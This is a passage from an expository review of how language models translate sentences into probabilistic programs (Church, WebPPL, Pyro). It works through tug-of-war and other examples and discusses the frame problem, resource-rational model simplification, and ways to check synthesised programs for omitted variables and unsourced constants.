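| If Mary played against Tom, who would win? | `(query (won-against '(mary) '(tom)))` |
| Sue is very strong. | `(condition (> (strength 'sue) 75))` |

Church puts the function first, so `(> a b)` means that a is greater than b. Because the prompt includes the probabilistic model, Codex tends to use functions the model defines, such as `won-against`, even for sentences that contain neither "won" nor "against". Older systems for translating sentences into programs needed hand-written rules or training on one narrow subject, and handled new phrasings poorly.

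The inference engine then answers each query by rejection sampling, subject to all the conditions given so far. A user can therefore mix facts and questions in any order, as in ordinary conversation.

### Tug-of-war, families, colliding balls and lunch

Wong and colleagues demonstrate the framework in four domains, with one or more hand-written Church models for each. The domain for probabilistic reasoning is tug-of-war. Each player's strength comes from a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and each player has a laziness rate between 0 and 1. Codex translates a story in which Josh beats Lio, then Alex, then the two of them together. The engine then gives a newcomer, Gabe, a 24% chance of beating Josh. After Gabe wins, the estimate of his strength falls if the user says that Josh often slacks off and rises if the user says that Josh is rarely lazy. This is explaining away,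 as in the Kay example, but here the user states the facts in English.

In the relational domain, the program generates random family trees. Each person finds a partner with probability 0.5, and couples have up to three children, for three generations. The user says that Avery and Blake are children of Charlie, and that Charlie is Dana's grandfather. One of Charlie's children must be Dana's parent, but it isn't clear which. When the user adds that Blake has two children, the probability that Blake is the parent rises above 80%. When the user adds that Dana is an only child, that probability drops to 0. The program had no function for "only child", but Codex still produced a working condition.

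The family example mixes deduction with graded inference, which is hard to do in a purely logical language. Wong and colleagues use Prolog as a comparison, a logic programming language whose rules run in one direction. Under a typical rule, a man is someone's grandfather if he is the parent of that person's parent. Given only that Charlie is Dana's grandfather, Prolog can't use the rule backwards to infer that the parent in between exists. Rejection sampling can make this inference because every family tree that satisfies the condition contains that parent.

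In the physical domain, a red object sits on a table to the left of a blue one. Both have random masses and shapes, and the red one gets a random push. The Church program includes a small physics simulator that computes friction, movement and collisions. The statement that the red ball gets a forceful push becomes a condition on the size of the force. To answer how fast the blue ball will move, the engine simulates the collision in each possible world that meets the conditions.

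In the social domain, people walk or cycle to lunch. The program randomly draws how much each person likes each restaurant, whether the restaurant is open and whether the person owns a bike. A planner, which is code that finds the best sequence of actions, then works out the route. Inference works backward from the route the user describes, keeping only the draws for which the planner would have chosen it. If someone loves pizza but takes a path away from the pizza place, the place is more likely to be closed.

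These demonstrations show that the components work together. Codex wrote valid Church programs that ran, and their answers changed in sensible directions. But the researchers chose the sentences, judged the translations by intuition and reported no error rate. They also didn't compare the answers with people's, though they mention early follow-up studies that began to do so. People also did most of the work in advance, and the physics model alone takes more than 400 lines. One of the example translations printed with that model is wrong, describing a blue ball as a red cube.

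### From new words to whole models

Sometimes a sentence doesn't fit the existing model. The family model had no function for "uncle", and Codex's first attempt at one accepted any sibling of a parent, so it counted aunts as uncles. A user can correct this by explaining the word. In the extended framework, Codex translates the explanation into a `define` statement that adds a function to the model. Codex could also define *pāan'i*, a Northern Paiute word for a father's sister, from a one-sentence explanation. An internet search for the word had found nothing, so Codex probably hadn't memorised the definition.

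Other sentences contradict the model and require a change to the program itself. If the user says that a team is only as strong as its strongest member, adding a condition can't express this, because the program adds up the members' strengths. An OpenAI editing tool made this change successfully, but Wong and colleagues offer it only as a simple example.

Codex also wrote a complete model from a prompt that contained an unrelated medical program, followed by an explanation of tug-of-war, one sentence at a time. In the explanation, strength varies widely from person to person, people are sometimes lazy, a lazy player pulls at half strength, and the stronger team wins. Codex wrote a definition for each sentence. The resulting model had the same structure as the hand-written one, with slightly different names and numbers.

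This is an easy case of model synthesis. The explanation named every variable and nearly every dependency, so Codex had to supply little besides the numbers. Tug-of-war was also a well-known example in cognitive science, and Codex's training data may have included similar programs. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely need such a thorough explanation to think about a situation.

### The stages of the Model Synthesis Architecture

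*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, by some of the same researchers, addresses the harder case in which the text leaves out information. Its system, the Model Synthesis Architecture, takes as input a short description of a situation, observations and questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B does all the writing and scoring, and the finished program is in WebPPL.

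The general design is to generate several candidates at each stage, score them and pass on the best. The researchers' actual settings were more modest:

| Stage | What the language model writes | Candidates | How the system chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parse | Conditions and queries, using functions that don't exist yet | 1 | No choice to make |
| Background | A plain-language account of the relevant variables, with a list of which depend on which | 8 | The language model scores them and the best one wins |
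| Program | WebPPL definitions for all the functions | 1 | Accepted if it runs and returns answers |
| Inference | Nothing | – | Rejection sampling, with 500 or 1,000 kept runs |

The system also has a scoring prompt for parses, but it has no effect when there is only one candidate. The researchers found that variety in the background descriptions affected the quality of the final program more than variety in the parses did. So they set the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, higher for the background (0.5) than for the two stages that produce code (0.2).

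At every stage, the prompt also contains worked examples from other situations. For a tug-of-war story, the examples come from subjects such as canoe racing and biathlon, but never from tug-of-war. Each example shows all the steps up to the one the language model has to perform.

The system can reject output at only two points, when the language model rates its own eight descriptions and when the program is run. No stage checks whether the program matches the description or whether its answers are plausible, and later stages can't repair earlier ones. The researchers say that working in stages gave the best results, but they base this on informal experience, not a systematic comparison.

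### Kay's shoulder, from sentence to answer

One test story shows how the stages work together. The researchers asked people online to act as sports commentators and add a detail that would change their prediction for an upcoming match. One participant wrote that Kay beat Avery in the first tug-of-war match but pulled a shoulder muscle, which limited Kay's pulling from then on.

**Parse.** With the names shortened, one parse of the sentence is:

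```
condition(pulledShoulder('kay', 1) && beat(['kay'], ['avery'], 1))
```

The `&&` means "and", and the 1 stands for the first match. Neither function has been defined yet. In rational meaning construction, the model is written first and limits what a translation can refer to. Writing the translation first, as here, lets it determine what the model must define, so the system can handle a shoulder injury that nobody had planned for.

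The parse leaves out that the injury limited Kay's pulling later. That is reasonable, because this part of the sentence describes cause and effect, which belongs in the model, not in a condition. But the effect will be lost unless a later stage adds it back.

The language model then writes eight background accounts of how tug-of-war works in this story. The chosen account covers strength and effort, with stronger athletes tending to try harder. It also includes pulled shoulder muscles, which are rare, can happen to any athlete in any match, and weaken the athlete in later matches. The language model has restored the missing effect in a form that applies to every athlete.

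**Dependencies.** Along with each account, the language model lists the variables and what each depends on. Again with shortened names, the main part of the list is:

```
effort       depends on  strength
hurtEarlier  depends on  pulledShoulder
pull         depends on  strength, effort, hurtEarlier
teamPull     depends on  pull
beat         depends on  teamPull
```

The researchers added this step because it made the programs follow the plain-language account more accurately. They expect better language models to need it less.

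**Program.** The language model now writes a WebPPL function for each item, with the matching sentence of the background account above it as a comment. The functions that deal with the injury look roughly like this:

```
var pulledShoulder = mem(function(athlete, match) {
  return flip(0.05)
})
var pull = mem(function(athlete, match) {
  var hurt = anyEarlier(match, function(m) {
    return pulledShoulder(athlete, m)
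  })
  var base = hurt ? 0.7 * strength(athlete) : strength(athlete)
  return base * effort(athlete, match) / 100
})
```

An injured athlete pulls at 70% of normal strength, and effort then scales the result. The numbers 0.05 and 0.7 are invented. `anyEarlier` stands for a helper function that looks through the previous matches. The examples had to include this idea because the system couldn't infer "before" and "after" by itself.

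**Inference.** WebPPL runs the program with rejection sampling and keeps only the runs in which Kay pulls a muscle in match 1, Kay beats Avery, and all the other reported results occur. It uses these runs to answer all the questions at once.

The researchers treat each pass through this process as one simulated person with one view of the situation. They ran ten passes for each story, each with its own parse, background and program, and pooled the answers. On the stories with added details, the pooled answers came closer to people's judgments than Llama's direct judgments did.

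### What the structure does

The injury affects both Kay's chances in the next match and what we can infer about Kay's strength from the other results. An injured Kay needs to be about 43% stronger than an equally hard-working, healthy opponent to win (1/0.7 = 1.43). Losing match 2 is therefore weaker evidence that Kay is weak, and winning it is stronger evidence that Kay is strong. Both inferences follow because `hurt` is an input to `pull`.

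The program also allows for injuries that the commentator never mentioned, which the commentator probably didn't intend. `pulledShoulder` applies to every athlete in every match. The condition establishes that Kay has a pulled muscle in match 1, but every other athlete still has a 5% chance of one in each match. Over three matches, that gives each of them a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of at least one injury, before the program takes the results into account. A human listener would probably assume that a commentator who reports one injury would have reported the others too. The program doesn't include this assumption because it has no model of what a commentator would mention.

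The injury also makes inference slower. Kay has a pulled muscle in match 1 in only 1 run in 20, and beats Avery in about half of those. This one sentence therefore rules out about 39 runs in 40, so keeping 500 runs would take about 20,000 attempts even with no other observations. That is why the researchers kept 500 runs instead of 1,000 for the stories with added details.

### Vague words

Both systems need definitions in code for words like "strong". Rational meaning construction usually turns them into cut-offs. Codex translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9, and "several" members of a team as at least three.

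Whether a cut-off is sensible depends on the distribution it is applied to. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, about 31% of players count as pretty strong, and about 11% pass the researchers' example cut-off of 75 for "very strong". Both seem reasonable. In the physics prompt, however, they translate "quite heavy" as a mass above 3.5, although masses are the absolute values of draws from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 3. About 69% of objects are then quite heavy, including many that are lighter than average. A reader would notice the problem only by comparing `(> mass 3.5)` with the definition of mass elsewhere in the program.

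The cut-off Codex chose for "pretty strong" affects the answer. Conditioning on a strength above 60 raises a player's expected strength from 50 to about 73, whereas a cut-off of 70 would have raised it to about 80. A sharp cut-off also means that a player described as pretty strong can have a strength of 60.1 but not 59.9.

A programmer can soften this by making the cut-off uncertain too:

```
var cutoff = uniform(50, 80)
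condition(strength('sue') > cutoff)
```

The engine then infers the cut-off and Sue's strength together, using any other players described with the same word as further evidence about the cut-off. This is closer to how linguists with a probabilistic view of meaning treat vague words. It takes more computation, and somebody still has to choose 50 and 80.

Wong and colleagues see the cut-offs Codex writes as a shortcut for this kind of inference. Codex was trained on text that uses "most" and "a few" in many contexts, so it can write down a plausible interpretation directly. When they sampled repeatedly at higher temperatures, Codex sometimes translated "most" as more than half and sometimes as more than 80%. This variation is arguably appropriate, since people also differ, but a system that takes a single translation loses it.

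Another drawback of the shortcut is that new information can change the program's conclusions but not the translation of an earlier sentence, unless the system translates that sentence again. Suppose a user says that Sally has many mugs, and Codex translates this as at least five. If the user then adds that Sally is a porcelain wholesaler with a warehouse, a person would take "many mugs" to mean thousands, but the program would still use at least five.

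### Several readings and unspoken meaning

Some sentences are ambiguous even though they contain no vague words. "Kay and Avery beat Blake" could describe one match that Kay and Avery won as a team, or two matches that they won separately. If we use the strengths from the tug-of-war model and ignore laziness, the team win raises Kay's expected strength only from 50 to about 52, because two people usually outpull one. The two separate wins raise it to about 58. Both readings produce valid programs, so checking that the code runs can't show which reading the speaker meant.

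Rational meaning construction treats the meaning of a sentence as a distribution over pieces of code, which a system would ideally weigh against one another. In practice, each run uses one translation. The Model Synthesis Architecture recovers some of this variety by simulating ten people. In one story, Kay hasn't slept enough and can barely stay awake during the race. One parse includes both facts, while another includes only the lack of sleep. In another story, Taylor is new to canoe racing and is competing for only the second time. The parses treat these as two separate facts. If the later program gave each fact its own effect on Taylor's speed, it would count the same inexperience twice.

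Translation can also lose what a sentence suggests without stating. In the story about Josh, the narrator says that Lio and Alex couldn't beat him "even working as a team", which suggests that the two cooperated well. Codex's translation records only that they didn't win. Wong and colleagues defend this as keeping what is relevant to the model, and the model has no variable for teamwork. This limit is sensible for a fixed model, but it means that a translation can keep only hints about things the model already represents.

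The Model Synthesis Architecture can add a variable for a hint, but it may treat the hint as stronger evidence than it is. One commentator described Quinn as a newcomer to canoe racing. In the language model's background account, inexperienced racers put in less effort and are "probably" less strong. The program, however, defines an inexperienced racer as someone whose effort and strength are both below a cut-off. Conditioning on Quinn's inexperience therefore rules out the possibility that Quinn is strong, although neither the commentary nor the background account implies this. To keep the "probably", the program would have to sample inexperience as a separate random variable and make low strength more likely, but not certain, for inexperienced racers.

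Wong and colleagues leave open how to divide this work between translation and inference. A program could include a model of the speaker, with a probability for each thing the speaker might have said in each possible situation. The engine could then infer that the other athletes are probably healthy because the commentator mentioned only Kay. That would put the assumption about the speaker into the code, where someone could inspect it, but the program would be longer and slower to run.

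### From WebPPL to Pyro

Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) built the pipeline in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* on the Model Synthesis Architecture, but switched from WebPPL to Pyro, a probabilistic language embedded in Python. They switched mainly because current language models are generally better at writing and correcting Python than WebPPL. Pyro also gave them access to PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

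They also had a different aim, which was to produce training data for other language models, so their pipeline invents the situations as well. A language model proposes a story and its questions, identifies the hidden variables and the observations, and then writes the Pyro program. The engine computes the answers by MCMC or rejection sampling. The pipeline produced 14,912 stories about sports, healthcare and general subjects, with 59,633 questions. Nobody could correct that many programs by hand, so it matters more that the model can write the language reliably than that the language is elegant.

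Zhang and colleagues checked their Pyro programs against the published WebPPL programs on the same stories, and the answers agreed closely. This suggests that switching from WebPPL to Pyro did little harm. It is weaker evidence that the programs are right, since the new pipeline copies the old one's general approach and could share its mistakes.

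## Which facts belong in the model: relevance and the frame problem

The relevance problem is how to choose which of the many things one knows should enter the model of a situation. Two programs can agree closely because both leave out the same thing, and inference won't reveal the omission, since it uses only the variables in the program. Philosophers often call the relevance problem "the frame problem", a name that also refers to an older and narrower puzzle in logic. Both problems are easy to confuse with the inability of any finished program to take in information about a variable it lacks.

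### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by drawing inferences in a formal language. Such a program needs rules about what each action changes. The original frame problem is that it also seems to need rules about what each action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: a painted object takes the colour of the paint, and a moved object is in its new place. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

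Extra rules called frame axioms can close this gap, but far too many would be needed. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so 50 actions and 100 properties would require nearly 5,000 axioms. Logicians instead wanted a single default that everything stays as it is unless there is evidence of a change. This default has open-ended exceptions (moving an object into a pot of paint does change its colour), so they needed non-monotonic logics. They found workable solutions after considerable difficulty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this technical problem as more or less solved.

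Probabilistic programs mostly avoid the frame problem through the arguments of their functions. Kay's memoised strength depends on the person, not the match, so it stays the same from one match to the next without a separate rule. Facts that hold for only part of the time, such as an injury that begins in one match and lasts through later ones, are harder to handle.

The default assumption that properties stay the same unless something changes them also depends on a sensible choice of properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by calling every particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. If being a fridgeon counts as a property, switching on the fridge changes every particle in the universe. So somebody has to choose the variables before any rule about change can help.

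### Finding what matters among everything one knows

Fodor and Daniel Dennett used the name for a wider problem, which is how to find the beliefs that need revising without checking all of them. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It has to update its belief about where the cup is, but not its belief about the room temperature. If there was a spoon in the cup, though, the spoon has moved too. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards the philosophical versions as only superficially related to the original, and this seems right, because a complete solution to the painting puzzle wouldn't make the robot consider the spoon.

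To consider only relevant facts, the robot must work out which facts are relevant, and that depends on the task. It needs to know that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf under the cup is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for relevance lead to a regress, because the robot would have to recognise the context to know which rule applies, and it could recognise the context only by features it had already picked out as relevant.

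Fast search doesn't solve the problem of deciding which facts are relevant. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but someone has to think of searching for those two words together. It also doesn't help much to point out that people overlook things too, and that a robot could stop searching after a while. Fodor accepted that human thinking has limits but replied that this doesn't tell us when to stop searching.

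Kay's loss is a small example of the same problem. The relevant facts could include Kay's sleep, shoes, opponent and recent quarrel with the coach, and whether the result counted for anything.

### News that a finished program can't take in

If the programmer never thought of slackness, the only random choices in Kay's program are whether Kay is strong and who wins the match. Kay wins with probability 0.9 if strong and 0.3 if weak. After a loss, the odds that Kay is strong are 0.1 to 0.7, a probability of 0.125.

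Suppose the spectator reports that Kay was slack. In the full program, this raised the probability from 0.23 to 0.44. The smaller program doesn't define `slack`, so adding `condition(slack)` produces an error, and leaving the report out keeps the answer at 0.125. The full program gives the same answer when the spectator reports that Kay was trying, so omitting slackness in effect assumes that everyone always tries.

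A more careful author could leave slackness out as a variable but allow for it in the numbers. A strong Kay wins 78% of matches when we average over slack and serious ones, and a weak Kay wins 26%. With these numbers, the small program gives the right answer after the loss but still can't respond to the report:

| Program | Kay is strong, after the loss | After the report of slackness |
| --- | --- | --- |
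| Includes slackness | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Omits it, assumes Kay tries | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Omits it, averages over it | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The averaged program is harder to catch. Anyone who compared it with the full program on the loss alone would find no error.

Model synthesis avoids this limitation by writing a new program whenever the situation changes. But each program requires a new choice of variables, so the wider problem of deciding which facts are relevant remains.

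### Two approximations

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* states what this choice has to achieve. Let K be everything the reasoner knows, τ the problem and A the answer. Ideally the reasoner would compute P(A | τ, K), but this would take far too long, and most of K has no bearing on the problem. Model synthesis therefore relies on two approximations, where K′ is the small part of K that seems relevant and M is the program:

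P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | τ, K)

P(A | M) ≈ P(A | τ, K′)

The first approximation holds if the knowledge left out of K′ would barely have changed the answer. Sometimes this is provable. Suppose that bad sleep affects Kay's results only by making Kay slack. Once we know whether Kay was slack, sleep gives no further information about Kay's strength, so we can leave it out. Statisticians say that slackness screens off sleep. Usually no such argument is available, and checking directly would require the full computation that the approximation is meant to avoid. The remaining evidence is indirect. One can put omitted facts back one at a time and see whether the answer changes, though this only tests facts that someone has thought of. One can also look at how well the method has done on similar questions with known answers.

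The second approximation is easier to examine because both sides are written down. In the Model Synthesis Architecture, the plain-language background account serves as K′. The architecture's designers compared it with the code and found mismatches. In some cases the account stated that the team with the higher average speed wins, but the program didn't compute an average. If such a program added up the speeds instead, three slow rowers could beat two fast ones.

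How well either approximation works also depends on the question. The averaged program for Kay is exact for a question about strength after one loss but useless for one about effort. The designers' formula selects the program with the highest score, which could weigh expected accuracy against computing time. Their system instead uses the language model's ratings of its own drafts and a check that the code runs, neither of which measures how far an approximation is from P(A | τ, K).

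### What a variable is worth

How would an ideal reasoner choose a small model? Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, give an answer in terms of costs. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time and computation. Let P be the full model and P* a smaller one. The best small model minimises

KL(P ‖ P*) + cost(P*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the small model's answer is from the full model's. The penalty could be a fixed amount per variable.

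In Kay's case, after the loss, the program that assumes Kay tries gives 0.125 instead of 0.23, a divergence of about 0.06 bits. After the spectator reports slackness, it gives 0.125 instead of 0.44, a divergence of about 0.43 bits. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per variable, slackness is worth including only after the spectator's report. A variable's relevance therefore depends on the evidence as well as the question.

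Icard and Goodman apply the idea to tomorrow's weather, which could in principle depend on the weather of every past day. In their model, each day's state is a hidden variable. With a penalty of 0.02 bits for each day included, the best model never includes more than three days, even when the weather is very persistent.

In another of their examples, Mary is wearing cycling gloves. She may be going cycling and have her bicycle with her, or she may have lost her usual gloves. With one set of parameters, the full model gives a probability of 0.673 that she has her bicycle, while a model that omits the possibility of lost gloves gives 0.955. This error is serious but unusually large. Across more than seven million parameter settings, the average loss from omitting that possibility is only about 0.06 bits.

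The smaller model can even lead to better guesses. Suppose a reasoner imagines a single situation and guesses whatever is true in it. With the full model, the guess is right 56% of the time (0.673² + 0.327²). With the smaller model, it is right 66% of the time, because the exaggerated probability makes the reasoner choose the likelier answer more often. This advantage depends on guessing from one sample. A reasoner who always chose the likelier answer would be right 67% of the time with either model. Program pipelines draw hundreds of samples and report a probability, so with the smaller model they would wrongly report about 0.955 instead of 0.673.

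The theory also fits a pattern in how people reason. People often ignore other possible causes when they predict an effect from a cause, but do so much less when they infer a cause from an effect. If there is a 5% chance that the effect happens by itself, ignoring other causes loses about 0.36 bits on average in prediction and 0.92 bits in diagnosis. So people tend to simplify where it does less harm. But Icard and Goodman mention experiments in which people ignored other causes even though it led to very bad predictions. Inferring Kay's weakness from a loss is diagnosis, where leaving out a rival cause such as slackness does the most harm.

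The theory has a gap as a method for finding variables, because computing the divergence requires the full model's answer. A reasoner who already had that answer would not need the small model. Icard and Goodman acknowledge this, calling theirs a "god's eye" view that leaves open how the mind finds the right submodel.

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) tested a related theory with mazes in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. They define the value of a simplified representation as the usefulness of the plan it leads to, minus the number of causes and effects it includes. The plan has to work in the real world, so somebody who ignores the couch when planning a path across the living room may trip over it.

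In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more aware of the obstacles that the theory predicted would be worth representing. To test whether people were simply noticing what was near their path, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. The theory still predicted which obstacles people remembered. The results also held up in comparisons with control groups who looked at the same patterns or followed a marked trail without having to plan. The planning experiments had 825 participants in total.

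This is good evidence that people simplify sensibly when they can see the options. But every maze had a short list of obstacles, and most of the experiments showed them all on the screen during planning. Fodor's robot has no such list. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good simplifications, and Castanheira (2025), in *How attention shapes simplified mental representations*, states that this is still unknown. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* tests whether spatial attention helps select the obstacles. Spatial attention could explain a good deal about how people plan in mazes, but it's less clear how it would apply to facts in memory, which have no position on a screen.

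### When a person chooses the variables

One way to use a language model is to have it supply typical facts while a person decides on the variables. Lew, Tessler and colleagues, in *Leveraging Unstructured Statistical Knowledge in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, tried this in 2020. They wrote programs by hand but added a function called `noun`, which asks the language model XLNet to fill a blank in a sentence. Another function draws a plausible price or weight for an object from a database of quantities mentioned on the web. Their program for household objects works like this:

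1. Draw a room by filling the blank in a sentence about rooms in a home.
2. Draw an object by filling the blank in a sentence about objects in that room.
3. Draw a price and a weight for that object.
4. Keep the draws that match the observations, for instance a kitchen and a price of $50.

The program then suggests kettles, saucepans and mixers. The researchers collected one-word answers to such questions from 113 people and compared the program with XLNet answering directly. The program gave 71% of the human answers a higher probability than XLNet did.

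People were asked to name something in a bathroom that weighs 15 pounds and has a given price. One person answered "shampoo" for $8 and another gave the same answer for $90. The program gave both answers a low probability, especially the $90 one. It does not account for the possibility that someone bought the shampoo in bulk, which would explain both the weight and the price, because it has no variable for quantity. Once it has drawn the object, it draws price and weight independently. The same omission would affect rice, paint and batteries.

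A reader can find this gap in the code, because price and weight both depend only on `item`. Another failure is hidden in the statistics. When people answered "tablet" for a light, expensive object, the program rated the answer unlikely because its database treated tablets as pills.

### What the synthesised programs left out

Omissions are harder to predict when a language model also chooses the variables. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* reports three kinds of failure, all from Llama 3.1 70B.

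Many programs mishandled time. The language model often wrote code in which a pulled shoulder didn't limit an athlete in later matches, until the researchers supplied helper functions for the order of events. It could then apply the same ideas to new injuries. But because people had supplied the missing concept, the finished programs make the model seem better at finding such concepts by itself than it was.

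The programs also stuck too closely to the examples in the prompt. The language model could rearrange familiar parts for an unfamiliar sport but struggled to invent new parts when the sport needed them. The published account of biathlon, which combines skiing and shooting, may show this. It has stronger athletes shoot more accurately, much as the accounts of tug-of-war and canoe racing have stronger athletes try harder. It doesn't link skiing speed to shooting accuracy. In real biathlon, athletes who ski hard arrive at the range out of breath and find it harder to shoot well. A program based on the published account couldn't represent an athlete who slows down before the range to shoot better.

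The system's simulated people also varied too little. The researchers gave people and the system detailed stories, then similar stories that didn't explain how the variables affect one another. People's answers changed considerably between the two versions, but the system's stayed much the same. People apparently filled the gaps in different ways, while the simulated people mostly filled them in one way.

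This lack of variety makes agreement between programs less reassuring. If ten programs each independently had a 30% chance of missing some factor, all ten would miss it about 6 times in a million. If they all follow the same template, they could all miss it 30% of the time.

These results are from 2025, and much stronger language models now exist. The researchers expected larger models, or models trained for this task, to depend less on the examples. Less dependence would mean fewer omissions, but the remaining ones would be no easier to see.

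### Does the language model solve the relevance problem?

A language model arguably does solve the frame problem. Fodor and Dreyfus were mainly criticising systems that store facts as sentences and apply explicit rules to decide which ones matter, and a language model does neither. Given a tug-of-war story that mentioned an energy drink, Llama wrote that the drink affects the match in which someone takes it, and the program raised that athlete's pull by 30%. Nobody had written a rule connecting energy drinks with tug-of-war. A search engine can't make that connection, because it has to be given both words. People can't explain how the right consideration occurs to them either, but we don't usually conclude that they have failed to solve the problem.

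However, the stories made the problem easier than it usually is. They named the main variables, and any detail that participants added named the new variable. Llama had to work out what an energy drink does, but it didn't have to come up with the idea of an energy drink itself. In everyday reasoning, the decisive factor is often one that nobody has mentioned. For example, someone guessing what is in a heavy package at a neighbour's door may find it helpful to remember that the neighbour has been walking a new dog.

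A bigger concern is that the program lists the variables the language model included but not the ones it rejected. The architecture produces eight background accounts, and a reader who had the seven rejected ones could look for factors that appear only there. But all eight come from the same language model and the same examples, so they could all omit the same relevant factor.

*CASSANDRA* (2026) illustrates this dependence in a different setting. It describes a system that learns to plan in a simulated coffee shop and a simulated theme park, using a language model to propose which variables affect which. Unlike a program about one match, the system can also learn from data, but its performance still depends on the language model's knowledge and on how well someone has described the environment. The system also assumes that the variables are already sorted into predictable and random ones.

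Language models have made real progress on finding relevant facts, which is what matters most to someone who only wants good answers. For an overseer, the problem has mostly moved into the neural network, which now chooses the variables. A programmer used to make that choice and could be asked to defend it, but nobody can read how the network makes it. An overseer can still test the outcome.

### Testing for missing variables

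Before looking at the program, the overseer asks for defeaters, which are facts that would change the conclusion. For "Kay is weak", a person or a second language model might suggest that Kay was slack, had the flu, was playing a champion or lost on purpose. The overseer then tries to write each suggestion as a condition in the ten-line program. Only slackness can be written this way, so the other three may be omissions.

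A program need not include every relevant fact. Suppose Kay has the flu with probability 0.02 and, when sick, loses 95% of matches whether strong or weak. Adding this to the program changes the probability that Kay is strong after a loss only from 0.23 to 0.24. But if someone then reports that Kay had the flu, the probability rises to 0.5, because the loss is no longer evidence about strength. A rare factor can make almost no difference to the program's answers until somebody mentions it, which is a good reason to write a new program when they do.

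**Rebuilding the model after news.** The overseer gives the system the original story plus the news and compares the new program's answer with the old one. If the answer should have changed and didn't, the new program probably omits the connection. A change is harder to interpret, since the language model may also have altered other assumptions while rewriting the code. To check for this, the overseer can remove the new condition and rerun the new program. In the flu example, the answer should return to about 0.24. If it came out at 0.40, something other than the news would have changed.

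This test matters most in conversations, where facts arrive one at a time. The published experiments with the Model Synthesis Architecture presented each story all at once, so they don't show whether the programs it writes after each new fact would be consistent with each other.

**Comparing independently written lists.** Two people or language models independently list the factors that could affect the answer. Any factor that appears on only one list is worth checking. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many factors both have missed, using the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one list has eight factors, the other has six, and four appear on both. The second list then contains half of the first list's factors. If it also contains half of all the factors, there are twelve in total. The two lists together have ten, so both have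 missed about two.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. Two lists from the same language model will overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimated number of missing factors too low. It's better to use language models from different developers, with different examples in their prompts, or to ask people for one of the lists. BIRD and ANCHOR, two systems in which a language model writes out the factors in a decision, already produce lists that someone could compare. The overseer also has to decide when two entries name the same factor. "Tired", "slept badly" and "not trying" could be three factors or one, and the estimate depends on how they are counted.

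## Where the numbers in the program come from, and how good they are

Someone who lists slackness, flu and a strong opponent as factors that could explain Kay's loss must also give numbers for how common each one is and how much it affects the result. In a program pipeline, the language model usually supplies these numbers and rarely gives a source.

### Three constants from published programs

The example programs in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* contain several constants that no participant provided, including a 0.05 chance of pulling a shoulder muscle, a factor of 0.7 for an injured shoulder and a factor of 1.3 for an energy drink. The participants who thought of these events described them only in words.

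Llama described pulled muscles in its background account as happening at "a rare frequency", then turned "rare" into a 0.05 chance of injury. A tournament organiser could check this number by counting how often athletes get hurt. In a match with four athletes, it implies at least one pulled shoulder about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), which seems high for a friendly competition.

A physiotherapist could test the 0.7 by measuring how hard people pull before and after a shoulder strain. The results would vary, since "pulled a muscle" covers both a slight strain and a bad tear, but the program uses one value for every injury. Judging whether 0.7 is sensible also requires looking at the rest of the program, because its effect depends on how much athletes differ in strength. Suppose strengths have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and everyone tries equally hard. An average athlete who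 is injured drops to 35 and still beats about 23% of opponents. If the mean were 100 and the standard deviation 10, the same injury would drop an average athlete to 70, who would beat only about 0.1% of opponents.

Researchers could test the 1.3 by giving some athletes an energy drink and others a placebo. A 30% gain in strength would be a remarkable result. But the architecture was designed to predict people's judgments, and people who read that an energy drink has "just kicked in" may well expect a large effect. The number could therefore be useful for predicting readers' judgments even if it is a poor basis for predicting who wins the match.

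The values 0.7 and 1.3 are suspicious because they are exactly 30% below and above 1. The language model may have chosen round numbers, or the example programs in the prompt may have influenced its choice. The designers found that these examples affected the model's output too much.

The choice of constants can even reverse a conclusion. In one synthesised canoe-racing program, the probability of low effort is 0.05 for a strong athlete, 0.8 for a weak one and 0.2 for anyone in between, although the background account described effort only as "somewhat contingent" on strength. Kay's program sets the chance of slackness at 0.2 regardless of strength, and the report that Kay was slack raised the probability that Kay is strong from 0.23 to 0.44. If we replace the 0.2 with 0.05 for a strong Kay and 0.8 for a weak one, the probability after the loss is 0.13, and the report lowers it to 0.05 because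 slackness is now further evidence that Kay is weak rather than an excuse for the loss.

### Sources and roles

Some numbers come from the text. For example, the instructions in the ping-pong experiment gave a 10% chance of underperforming, which a program can copy. Other numbers come from data, such as a count of Kay's past results. A language model may also reproduce a published statistic, such as how common a disease is, or produce a plausible value on the spot.

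Guesses and remembered statistics look the same in code. Unless a comment cites a source, a reader has to treat both as invented numbers. Even then, somebody would have to look the source up, because language models can invent sources too.

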